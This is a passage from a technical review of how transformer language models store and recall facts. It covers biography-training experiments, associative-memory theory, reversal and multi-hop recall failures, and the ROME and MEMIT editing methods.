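With a single biography, the employer could be read no better than chance from the earliest point until the word just before it. The model had learned the employer as the continuation of a text that mentions a particular birth date, city, university and field of study, but a question about the employer supplies only the name, not those details. The birth date, which came straight after the name, was a partial exception, with 33% of answers correct.

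When a model was trained on varied biographies, a person's employer could be read from its hidden states before any attribute had appeared in the text. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model trained this way stores a person's attributes almost entirely at the name.

### Why the text matters

This is probably because training only rewards the model for predicting the next token. If the birth date, city and university always precede the employer, any combination of them predicts the employer as well as the name does. When the sentences are shuffled, only the name always comes before the fact being predicted.

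Another version of the data supports this explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the sentences of each biography in pairs, so that the birth date always came before the birth city. The classifiers then predicted the birth city much better once the birth date had appeared, because the model had partly tied the city to the date instead of the person.

The causal mask permits both ways of storing a fact. The two extremes in the table come from the same architecture and the same facts, so enrichment at the name can't follow from the architecture alone. The architecture still matters, because BERT-style models could not answer the questions even after training on varied text, unless the attribute was a single word or several independent words.

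The classifier results fit relation-agnostic enrichment fairly well. At "was born on", the model needs only a date, yet the classifier can also read the employer. That information doesn't come from the classifier itself, because the same method fails on the model trained on single biographies. But the classifier reads the last layer at a point after the name, so its results don't show which components supplied the employer, or whether the model uses that information when it answers a question.

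Variety isn't necessary for every fact. When only some people, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call "celebrities", had varied biographies, answers about the others also improved. Including questions and answers about half of the people from the start of training raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, with just one biography per person. A model that has learned to store facts by name for some people seems to do the same for others. An obscure company that appears in only one press release might therefore have its owner stored at its name.

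### Two designs with almost the same capacity

Training on artificial facts shows which design a model learns, while theory can show whether one design stores facts more efficiently than the other. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) analyses a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP. The transformer receives a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and has to output the matching attribute.

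Their basic unit of storage is a matrix that links input vectors to output vectors. If $e_x$ is the vector for input $x$ and $u_{f(x)}$ the vector for the output that belongs to it, then

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$$

Multiplying $W$ by one input vector of length 1 gives

$$W e_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} u_{f(x')}\,(e_{x'} \cdot e_x)$$

The first term is the right output, and the rest is interference from the other links stored in the matrix. The interference stays small because random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. If each vector has $d$ numbers, the matrix has $d^2$ parameters and can store a number of links proportional to $d^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the vectors had to be exactly perpendicular, it could store only $d$ links. For $d = 1{,}000$, that would be a thousand links instead of roughly a million.

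Nichani and colleagues build two solutions from such memories. In one, the attention heads' value matrices hold the facts. They map "France" to the sum of all its attributes and "capital" to the sum of all capitals. When the model adds the two results, Paris is the only answer that appears in both. This closely resembles the additive mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia.

In the other solution, query-dependent retrieval, attention only adds the vectors for "France" and "capital", and the MLP links the sum to "Paris".

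Both solutions need a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of facts, though for the attention-only one this holds only if no relation has too many possible answers. No design can do much better. Nichani and colleagues prove that with $S$ subjects, $R$ relations and $D$ possible answers per relation, any model that makes no errors needs at least $SR \log_2 D$ bits, plus a smaller amount for learning which answers go with which relation. For 1,000 subjects, 10 relations and 128 possible answers per relation, the main term is 70,000 bits.

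When the researchers trained small models on this task, the number of facts the models could learn grew linearly with their total number of parameters. Attention and MLP parameters were largely interchangeable, as long as there was enough attention to pick out the subject and relation. Capacity is therefore no reason to expect facts to be stored in one kind of sublayer rather than the other.

The additive solution has two weaknesses that the MLP solution avoids. First, it requires that no two relations share answers. If birthplaces and workplaces come from the same list of cities, a question about someone's birthplace supports their workplace just as strongly. Second, it needs vectors that grow with the number of possible answers. A relation such as "chief executive", which has almost as many answers as there are companies, would need a vector with nearly as many dimensions as there are companies.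 This second weakness might help explain why linear maps worked so badly for chief executives in GPT-J. However, the theory only shows that vectors of this length are sufficient, and a better additive design might work with shorter ones.

#### Learning the relation first

Nichani and colleagues also analysed the order in which a simplified version of the model learns. When there are many more subjects than relations, the model goes through a stage in which its output depends only on the relation. For example, when asked for the capital of France, it outputs a random capital. In a run with eight possible answers per relation, the model's error stayed for a while at the level expected from guessing among the eight, then fell to zero. A model with ordinary attention went through a similar stage.

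The relation heads and MLPs in Pythia, which promote countries or capitals regardless of the subject, may be left over from such a stage. Nobody has tested this by tracking those components through Pythia's training.

### Attributes in the embedding, selection in the MLP

Nichani and colleagues assume that every token has a fixed random vector, but real models learn these vectors. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show that learning the vectors makes a different design possible. They also let all relations share one pool of answers, so the additive solution would not work.

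In their construction, a subject's embedding has one block per relation, which holds the code for the subject's attribute under that relation. Together, these blocks are the bundle of attributes from the enrichment account, but they are present before any layer has processed the subject. Attention adds the relation's vector to the subject's, and the MLP then removes every block except the requested one.

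The codes consist of entries of 1 and −1. If $v_\ell$ is an entry in the block for relation $\ell$, and the question is about relation $j$, the MLP computes

$$[v_\ell - f_\ell(j)]_+ - [-v_\ell - f_\ell(j)]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The function $f_\ell(j)$ is 0 for the requested relation and at least 2 for all others. In the requested block, an entry of 1 gives $1 - 0 = 1$ and an entry of −1 gives $0 - 1 = -1$, so the code passes through unchanged. In every other block, both brackets contain negative numbers and the result is zero.

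#### How long the vectors have to be

For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, this construction needs vectors of length

$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the required length is $6 \times 16 \times 12 + 1 = 1{,}153$ numbers. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. Ravfogel and colleagues summarise this as $d = \Theta(R \log N)$, meaning that the required length grows in proportion to the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects.

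Trained models needed a much smaller length than the formula allows. With 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, a length of 128 was enough to learn every fact. When the researchers kept the subjects' embeddings fixed at random values, 16 relations required a length of 512. As they increased the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, the necessary length grew with the logarithm of that number when the model could learn the embeddings, and much faster when it could not.

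The vectors are shorter and the MLP is smaller, but total storage does not shrink. In the example, the table of 4,096 embeddings, each with 128 numbers, contains 524,288 numbers for 65,536 facts, or eight per fact. The facts are now stored in this table instead of in the MLP's weights.

#### Do trained models use this design?

Ravfogel and colleagues checked whether training had produced the structure they predicted. A linear map fitted for each relation could read the attribute almost without error from the embeddings of held-out subjects. When they altered an embedding so that it encoded a different attribute for one relation, the model's answer changed for that relation and mostly stayed the same for others.

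Ravfogel and colleagues' best evidence comes from giving a trained model new facts. They assigned every subject new random attributes, replaced the subjects' embeddings with ones calculated to encode those attributes, and left the rest of the model frozen. Without further training, the model reached what they describe as substantial accuracy on the new facts. An MLP that stored the old facts could not have done this. The same procedure gave results near chance in the model with random embeddings.

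The models' mistakes also differ. With vectors of length 48, too short for all the facts, a model with learned embeddings answered 59% of questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. In a model with random embeddings and about the same accuracy, 39% of errors were of this kind. The learned embeddings seem to hold several attributes that the MLP can no longer separate cleanly.

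This reverses the roles in the three-stage picture, where MLPs supply the attributes and attention selects one. As with the additive mechanism, deleting the MLP would stop the model from answering correctly, even though the MLP contains no facts about any subject. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe a version without an MLP, in which each relation has its own attention head that extracts the block for that relation.

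### Facts that only some questions can reach

In the biography experiments, the model could not retrieve some facts because it had not tied them to the name. Jang and colleagues taught Pythia-410M fictional capitals in plain statements, but it could not retrieve them because of the form of the request. In a run with five relations, changing only the colon in "- Capital of X:" to "is" raised accuracy on capitals from 0.002 to 0.814.

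Jang and colleagues then compared the state just before the answer under the two endings. They averaged the difference in that state between "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", which gave a direction that contains nothing about capitals. In a model trained only on capitals, adding this direction to the failing requests raised accuracy from 0 to 0.921. Adding the average difference between successful and failing requests worked about as well, but it had almost no effect once the researchers removed the first direction from it.

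#### Learning to retrieve before learning the fact

Models can learn to answer a new form of request by training on other facts. Jang and colleagues first trained one model on a set of capitals in five question formats and another on the same capitals as plain statements. Both then learned new capitals from identical statements. The researchers tested the new capitals with the format "- Capital of X:", which was in neither model's training data. The first model answered 97.7% of requests, and the second answered none. Replacing the first set of capitals with currencies gave 90%, and replacing it with wrong capitals still gave 64%.

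The researchers also produced the effect without practice. While a model was learning new capitals from plain statements, they shifted its state before the answer towards the state that other question formats produce. They stopped the shift after training, and the model completed "The capital of X:" with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for a model trained normally.

These results can be reconciled with those of Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models could not recover facts from single biographies, because the training texts differ. In a statement such as "The capital of X is Y", the country is right next to its capital and there is nothing else to tie the capital to. In a biography, several other attributes can separate a person's name from the employer. A model can therefore fail either because the fact is not tied to the subject or because the question doesn't trigger retrieval.

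Retrieval can be quick to learn even when the stored facts are query-dependent by design, so being able to learn it separately doesn't favour enrichment. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) start from an MLP that looks up each attribute from subject and relation together, and train only the attention. The model has to infer the relation from two examples, output it, and then give the attribute for a new subject. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy.

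#### A possible effect of word order

Jang and colleagues also tested sixteen phrasings on a model trained only on statements. Accuracy rose with the number of final words a phrasing shared with the training sentence:

| Final words shared with "The capital of X is" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One | 0.02 |
| Two | 0.42 |
| Three | 0.59 |
| Four | 0.97 |

They conclude that retrieval depends on the wording close to the answer. But the phrasings with one shared word all name the country before the relation, as in "X's capital is", while those with two or more name the country after the relation. The jump from 0.02 to 0.42 therefore coincides with a change in word order.

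Every training sentence in this experiment put the relation before the country, so the model may have learned to retrieve the capital from a hidden state at the country's name that already includes the relation. If so, "X's capital is" would fail because the country comes first and its hidden state lacks the relation. Even the model trained on five formats, all with the relation first, answered only 16.5% of requests in this form.

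An unfamiliar ending could explain the failure equally well. Taking the model's hidden state at the country name in "The capital of X is" and inserting it into "X's capital is" would help distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy rose, that would be evidence that a left-to-right model can learn query-dependent retrieval at the subject.

### From artificial facts to large pretrained models

The effect of varied text is probably the finding that transfers most directly. Web text describes famous subjects in many ways and orders, which should make a model more likely to store their attributes at the name. Allen-Zhu and Li report that Jiang and colleagues later confirmed their results on the pretrained Llama 7B. Merullo and colleagues found that linear edits work best for frequent facts, which is consistent with this, though frequent facts are also repeated more often in training, as well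 as being worded in more varied ways.

It is less clear how the embedding design would transfer to real names. In the artificial task, each subject is one token with its own embedding. The token "Music" in Beats Music appears in many other names, so its embedding can't store who owns the company. The early layers would have to build the bundle of attributes from the whole name, and their weights would need enough capacity to store the facts. This would be ordinary subject enrichment, with the attributes in the format the theory predicts.

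Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this format in Llama and Qwen models, using linear maps from the subject's state to the output vector for the attribute. On real facts that the models knew, the maps ranked the first token of the right answer highest in 53% to 55% of cases at the best layer. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right in 14% to 18% of cases. Accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way through the layers, later than one would expect if early MLPs did all the enriching.

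Some of this success may come from clues in the names. For facts about people, the maps could already extract considerable signal from the embeddings, before any layer had processed the name. They were most accurate, at about 85%, for the languages a person speaks, which a name often suggests. Names offer no such clues when facts are assigned at random, so the artificial experiments are cleaner but leave out a shortcut that real models use. Ravfogel and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational, because they tested the selection mechanism only in the small models.

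The single direction that controls retrieval in Pythia-410M matters less in Qwen2.5 1.5B, a somewhat larger model. After the same training on plain statements, Qwen answered 60% of the "- Capital of X:" requests without intervention. Adding the average difference between successful and failing requests raised accuracy to 99%. With the key direction removed from that difference, accuracy still reached 94%. Jang and colleagues suggest that Qwen has other components that support this format, perhaps because it had seen more such requests before the experiment.

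## What models get wrong when questions are reworded, reversed or chained

In the experiments with invented facts, a small model could complete a fact when asked one way and fail when asked another. Large commercial models have similar gaps. Their weights are not public, so outside researchers have to draw conclusions from which answers are right and which are wrong.

### Encoded facts and known facts

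Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, questioned 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They wanted to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has but fails to produce. They call a fact "encoded" if the model can reproduce it in a setting that resembles its training text, which they can test without using the weights.

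One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three members of another band, Friends Again. The researchers use two tests to check whether the model has encoded this fact. In one, they give the model the Wikipedia text up to the word "bassist" and let it continue. In the other, they give it the same passage followed by a question about the bassist's name. The model responds eight times to each test and passes if more than half of the gradable responses are right. The fact counts as encoded if the model passes either test.

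The model counts as knowing that the bassist Paterson formed Love and Money only if it answers four questions correctly without the passage. Two ask which bassist formed the band, and two ask which band Paterson formed. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is more conversational.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95% to 98% of the facts but fail to recall 26% to 34% when they have to answer immediately. They still fail to recall 11% to 12% when they can write out intermediate text first, which the researchers call thinking.

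Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass at least one of the two encoding tests for 99% of facts, but all four knowledge tests for only 66%. These numbers are close to the published ones, even though this hypothetical model has no separation between storage and access.

The same problem affects the finding that rare facts are encoded but hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It directly recalls 84.6% of the encoded facts in the popular group and 63.3% in the rare group. But the imaginary model shows a similar pattern when its chance of passing a test falls from 90% to 80%. Its encoded share drops only from 99% to 96%, while its known share drops from 66% to 41%. Comparisons that hold both groups of questions to the same standard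 are better evidence.

### Rewording

Calderon and colleagues compared two wordings of each question, Wikipedia's and a conversational one. They ran 104 statistical tests across models and types of question and found no significant difference between the wordings. In a shorter article for Google Research, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) list phrasing among the conditions that make recall harder when they differ from the training text. The 104 tests don't support including phrasing in that list.

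On the enrichment account, an unusual wording can only interfere with selecting the attribute. A query-dependent lookup could also treat both wordings alike, unless each wording relies on its own neurons, as Chen and colleagues argue for many facts. Wordings close to the source text should then work better. The null result counts somewhat against that view, but the tests compared overall results, so they could miss facts that fail under one wording if different facts fail under the other. The tested models have also had extensive practice in answering questions, unlike the small models that failed when the ending of a request changed.

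### Why a fact can be present but out of reach

The passage in the encoding test mentions the city, the year and the other members as well as the band's name, and the model may have learned "Bobby Paterson" as the continuation of all of these together. The model that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on single biographies would probably have passed nearly every encoding test of this kind, even though it could rarely answer a question that gave only the person's name. A model may therefore be unable to retrieve an "encoded" fact from the subject alone.

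A model that has tied a fact to its subject can still give a wrong answer in two ways. In the toy enrichment design, the vector for Beats Music contains "Apple", but an odd wording may fail to activate the owner selector, so the model doesn't select the attribute. In the toy query-dependent design, the same wording may produce an ownership signal of 0.4 instead of 1. The pair neuron then receives $1 + 0.4 - 1.5 = -0.1$ and stays inactive, so the model doesn't look up the attribute. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell these failures apart, and Calderon and colleagues count both as recall failures.

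### Reversal

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues named a more systematic failure, in which models that learn "A is B" do not learn "B is A". They trained models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model prompted with the description was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

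A memory that starts from the subject would behave this way. In the notation that Nichani and colleagues use for associative memories, the link from Barrington to her film is $W = u_{\text{film}}\, e_{\text{Barrington}}^\top$. A prompt about the film supplies $e_{\text{film}}$ instead, and the memory returns

$$W e_{\text{film}} = u_{\text{film}}\,(e_{\text{Barrington}} \cdot e_{\text{film}}) \approx 0$$

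because the two input vectors are almost perpendicular. To go from the film to its director, the model needs a separate link, $u_{\text{Barrington}}\, e_{\text{film}}^\top$, which the training text gave it no reason to form.

Both accounts predict the reversal curse, just as they predict that ROME edits fail on reversed statements. The curse is therefore good evidence that storage has a direction, but it doesn't favour either account.

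The direction in which a model can recall a fact seems to depend more on word order in the training text than on which entity a database would list as the subject. Berglund and colleagues also included statements that put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". On questions that give the name and ask for the description, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports 0% accuracy for Llama but about 80% for GLM, whose training includes filling in blanks. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also report large gains from training models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. They argue that the problem persists even with trillions of words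 of ordinary training text, because most facts are rare.

#### Reversed questions in newer models

On the Wikipedia facts, the difference between directions is much smaller. For the facts each model encodes, the table shows how many it could answer when the question ran in the same direction as Wikipedia's text ("direct") and in the opposite direction ("reverse"). Only the last column gives results with thinking.

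| Model | Open question, direct | Open question, reverse | Multiple choice, direct | Multiple choice, reverse | Gap on open questions with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | 83.0% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 2.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 83.0% | 74.0% | 86.0% | 90.7% | 2.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 77.4% | 85.1% | 92.0% | 7.2 points |

Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer. This is far from the total failure of 2023, but the tests are not equivalent. Facts about the invented celebrities appeared in only one order, while the web may well contain a page that introduces Paterson first and his band second. If newer models learned both links from such pages, the smaller gap would be weak evidence that they can reverse a fact they have seen in only one order.

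When models had four possible answers to choose from, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and Yona conclude that "the reversal curse is a recall problem" and that the models have learned the association in both directions. A simpler explanation is that once "Love and Money" appears among the options, the model can retrieve the band's bassist in the usual direction and compare him with Paterson, the name in the question, without needing a link from Paterson to the band.

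This could also explain why thinking nearly closes the gap in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, since a model that writes down candidate bands can check each one the same way. Calderon and colleagues attribute the benefit of thinking mainly to easier access to stored facts. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with 5% to 20% of those not encoded. Checking candidates would produce the same pattern, because it also requires the fact to be stored.

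### Chained questions

"The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" combines two facts. John Lennon performed "Imagine", and Yoko Ono was his spouse. The prompt doesn't mention Lennon, so the model has to work out this middle entity during the computation.

Suppose a question requires a model to identify John Lennon before it can name his spouse, Yoko Ono. If enrichment happens only in early layers, the model may identify Lennon too late for the MLPs in those layers to add his attributes. It should then often fail, even when it can answer both parts separately. A lookup at the final position could still succeed if "Lennon" and "spouse" both reach that position before the layers that link them to Ono.

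In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this in six Llama and Pythia models. They generated 82,020 chained questions from Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer". To check whether the hidden state at "Imagine" encoded the middle entity, Lennon, they inserted that state into an unrelated prompt that elicits a description and checked whether the model described him.

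It found the middle entity in 41% to 78% of cases. The first successful layer was early, on average about layer 9 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 27 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. For questions that the models answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the final position around layer 16 in Llama 2 7B and layer 31 in Llama 3 70B. In all six models, MLPs at that position ranked the model's answer first more often than attention did (68.5% versus 28.8% in Llama 2 13B). For single facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, attention had the larger share.

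This looks like a second lookup at the final position, after the early layers have identified Lennon. The layer numbers are approximate because the description prompt gives the model more layers to process the inserted state. In those layers, the model could get to Lennon from a state that only identified the song.

#### Feeding late states back into early layers

Biran and colleagues next examined questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer both parts. They saved a state from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer of the same prompt, and let the model continue. This "back-patching" runs the early layers again, this time on the later layer's result. The table shows how many wrong answers this corrected.

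| Model | State moved at "Imagine" | State moved at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

A repair counted if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. With so many attempts, some repairs may occur because an out-of-place state disrupts the wrong answer and the right one is the next most likely. Inserting equally many states from unrelated prompts would show how often this happens.

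The layers at which the repairs worked are better evidence than the overall rates. At the final position, Llama 2 13B benefited most when a state was moved from an upper layer to a lower one, as expected if lower layers can retrieve facts that upper layers can't. At "Imagine", however, the best states came from low layers. Those repairs probably gave the model another chance to find Lennon rather than his spouse.

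Timing explains only some of the failures. In Llama 3 8B, the middle entity became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it became readable slightly earlier in the failures. Depending on the model and position, no repair worked for 34% to 68% of failures. The results support the idea that some lookups work better in early layers, but not the stricter claim that retrieval is impossible later, since the models answered other chained questions with the second step in or near the upper half of the network.

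#### Stopping halfway

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) point out in *Back Attention* that both relations come before the song in these prompts, so the state at "Imagine" can already depend on them. They use prompts that put the subject first instead, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold.

Yu and colleagues began with 889 single facts in Llama 2 7B, such as "Mozart's mother is". For each fact, they scored neurons by how much each raises the probability of the answer, directly or by activating other neurons, and recorded the neurons' layers and positions. The high-scoring neurons at "Mozart" were in lower layers than those at "mother" and the final position. Yu and colleagues infer that the model retrieves facts in two rounds. In the first, MLPs and attention add and extract features of Mozart, which cover both of his parents. In the second, deeper MLPs and attention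 heads combine these features with "mother" at the relation and the final position to retrieve "Maria".

In this mixed position, relation-agnostic enrichment is followed by query-dependent retrieval. To check this, the researchers compared the scores of "Maria" and "Leopold" in each layer. The state at "Mozart" did not distinguish the right name from the wrong one, while scores at later positions increasingly favoured the right one. The causal mask guarantees the result at "Mozart", and the later preference could equally come from selecting an attribute or from looking it up.

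Yu and colleagues tested chained questions, such as who Mozart's mother married, using 568 chains of three people. They compared how the model ranked the right answer and two likely mistakes. The right answer ranked highest in 52.3% of cases, the middle person (Mozart's mother) in 42.4%, and the subject's own relative (Mozart's wife, Constanze) in 5.3%. So when the model went wrong, it had usually completed the first step.

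The causal mask helps explain why. The state at "mother" is the same whether the prompt ends there or continues with "'s spouse", so its upper layers already promote "Maria" as the next word. In the failures, the final position draws heavily on these layers at around layer 28 of 32, which raises "Maria" directly and leaves only a few layers to retrieve Leopold as her spouse. Yu and colleagues find that the link to Leopold becomes active, but too weakly to make him the model's answer, so they agree only partly with Biran and colleagues.

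Their remedy, back attention, runs the model once, then runs it again with an early layer attending to higher-layer states from the first pass. With back attention at layer 6, accuracy on chained questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B. Unlike back-patching, the method uses one fixed layer for every question, so a lucky choice among hundreds of layer pairs can't explain the gain. But it adds parameters and requires fine-tuning, so training on the task may account for part of the improvement. Fine-tuning the same number of parameters without access to higher layers would show how much.

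Biran and colleagues expect that letting a model write out its steps would work far better than back-patching. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the early layers can process the name like any other subject.

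## What successful edits show about where facts are stored

If researchers know where a model stores a fact, they should be able to change the fact by changing the weights there. Meng and colleagues applied this reasoning when they used ROME to test their hypothesis about middle-layer MLPs. They took ROME's success as evidence that they understood where and how GPT models store facts.

### How ROME rewrites one fact

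ROME changes only the output matrix $W_{out}$ of one MLP, written $W$ below. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys (patterns of activation) that this matrix already stores and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has set $W$ to the matrix with the smallest squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$, which means that

$$W K K^\top = V K^\top$$

To make the model say that Google owns Beats Music, ROME needs a new key $k_*$, a new value $v_*$, and a way to insert the pair.

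To get the key, the researchers have the model generate 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens and append the subject's name to each. They then average the activations $f(W_{in}x)$ at the last subject token. Since the texts are random, the key contains no information about the question.

To get the value, they use gradient descent to search for a vector that, when it replaces the MLP's output at "Music", makes the model complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Google". During the search, they put random texts before the prompt so that the vector works in different contexts. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Beats Music is a" close to the original, so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

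The last step is to find a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that satisfies $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ and otherwise disturbs the old pairs as little as possible. Minimising $\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2$ under this constraint, with a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, gives

$$\hat{W} K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the equation for the old matrix and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and therefore

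$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The update is a column times a row, so it has rank one. Whatever key $k$ the layer receives, the edit can only add some multiple of the same vector:

$$(\hat{W} - W)\,k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - W k_*)$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited subject and should be close to 0 for all others. $C$ measures how large the layer's keys usually are in each direction, and its inverse shifts the disturbance toward directions in which they are usually small. For example, if keys have two uncorrelated entries and the first is typically twice as large as the second, $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. If $k_* = (1,1)$, the key $(1,0)$ then receives 20% of the change and $(0,1)$ receives 80%. Without $C$, each would receive 50%. Meng and colleagues can't recover the original keys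 from training, so they estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text.

After single edits to GPT-2 XL, the model assigned a higher probability to the new attribute than to the old one in nearly all edited prompts and in 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects whose attributes should not change, it gave the correct attribute the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the new fact instead lowered that rate from 78.1% to 40.4%.

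### How MEMIT spreads a change over layers

ROME works poorly when researchers apply it many times in a row. After 10,000 ROME edits, GPT-J gave the new answer for only 21.0% of the edited facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method designed for large batches of edits, which reached 96.7%.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods pursue the same objective, except that ROME demands the exact new value while MEMIT accepts a small error. This allows one formula to insert a whole batch. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $R$ the differences between desired and current outputs, the change to a layer's matrix is

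$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is the covariance of the existing keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect them.

MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds a vector that would produce the new answer if it replaced the subject's state after layer 8, then subtracts the current state from it. It edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of this difference. That edit changes the input to later layers, so MEMIT recomputes the state before editing layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing. It continues this way until layer 8 supplies the remainder.

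### What the methods assume about retrieval

Both methods use a key that identifies only the subject. An edit to the owner of Beats Music and an edit to its founder would use the same key, and the relation would affect only the search for the new value. This matches the toy enrichment design, which has one neuron per company. An editor modelled on query-dependent retrieval would need a key that combines company and relation, taken from a position that has information about both.

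ROME's success somewhat supports the assumption about keys. Many CounterFact prompts put the relation first, as in "The mother tongue of X is". The edit can work on these prompts only if the activations at the subject resemble a key averaged over random texts. Since edits nearly always succeed, an earlier relation probably doesn't change those activations much.

A successful edit gives less support to the idea that the value contains the attribute. The search for the value runs the rest of the model and accepts any vector that leads to "Google". That vector might place Google in an owner subspace, or it might make Beats Music look more like YouTube, so that a later lookup returns YouTube's owner. The penalty on "Beats Music is a" discourages large changes of identity, but it applies to only one prompt.

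The algebra also doesn't require the matrix to belong to an MLP. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* applies the same update to several linear maps inside Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

### Tracing does not predict where edits work

Meng and colleagues used average causal traces to choose ROME's layer, and also tried edits at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best in the middle layers, close to where the average tracing effect was largest.

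Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the match also holds for individual facts. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many, the largest effect was outside the layers ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing layer 6 should work better for facts traced to layer 6 than for facts traced to layer 18.

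The researchers edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and scored the result by

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the score. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

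These percentages slightly overstate the case. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so ROME rarely failed and there were few failures for tracing to predict. Poor results at the last layer probably account for most of the large share explained by the choice of layer.

However, Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship with other measures, including success on reworded prompts, and with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a localisation method that zeroes states instead of adding noise. They also tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, some of which resemble causal tracing more closely.

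| Version of the task | Prompt during editing | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal | Make a false answer, such as "Sweden", more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noise added to the subject | Make "Spain" more likely |

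Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Causal tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points, although much more variance remained. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

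Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where a state carries information that can restore the answer. An edit shows that intervening at a particular place can change the answer, and that place could be somewhere other than where tracing finds the information.

An edit at another layer can work because the residual stream adds up the layers' outputs. If several MLPs together push towards "Apple" with a strength of 3, one edited MLP can push towards "Google" with a strength of 6. ROME's search continues until the new answer scores highest, so it compensates for the other layers' contributions. On this reading, the original association can remain in the weights after a successful edit.

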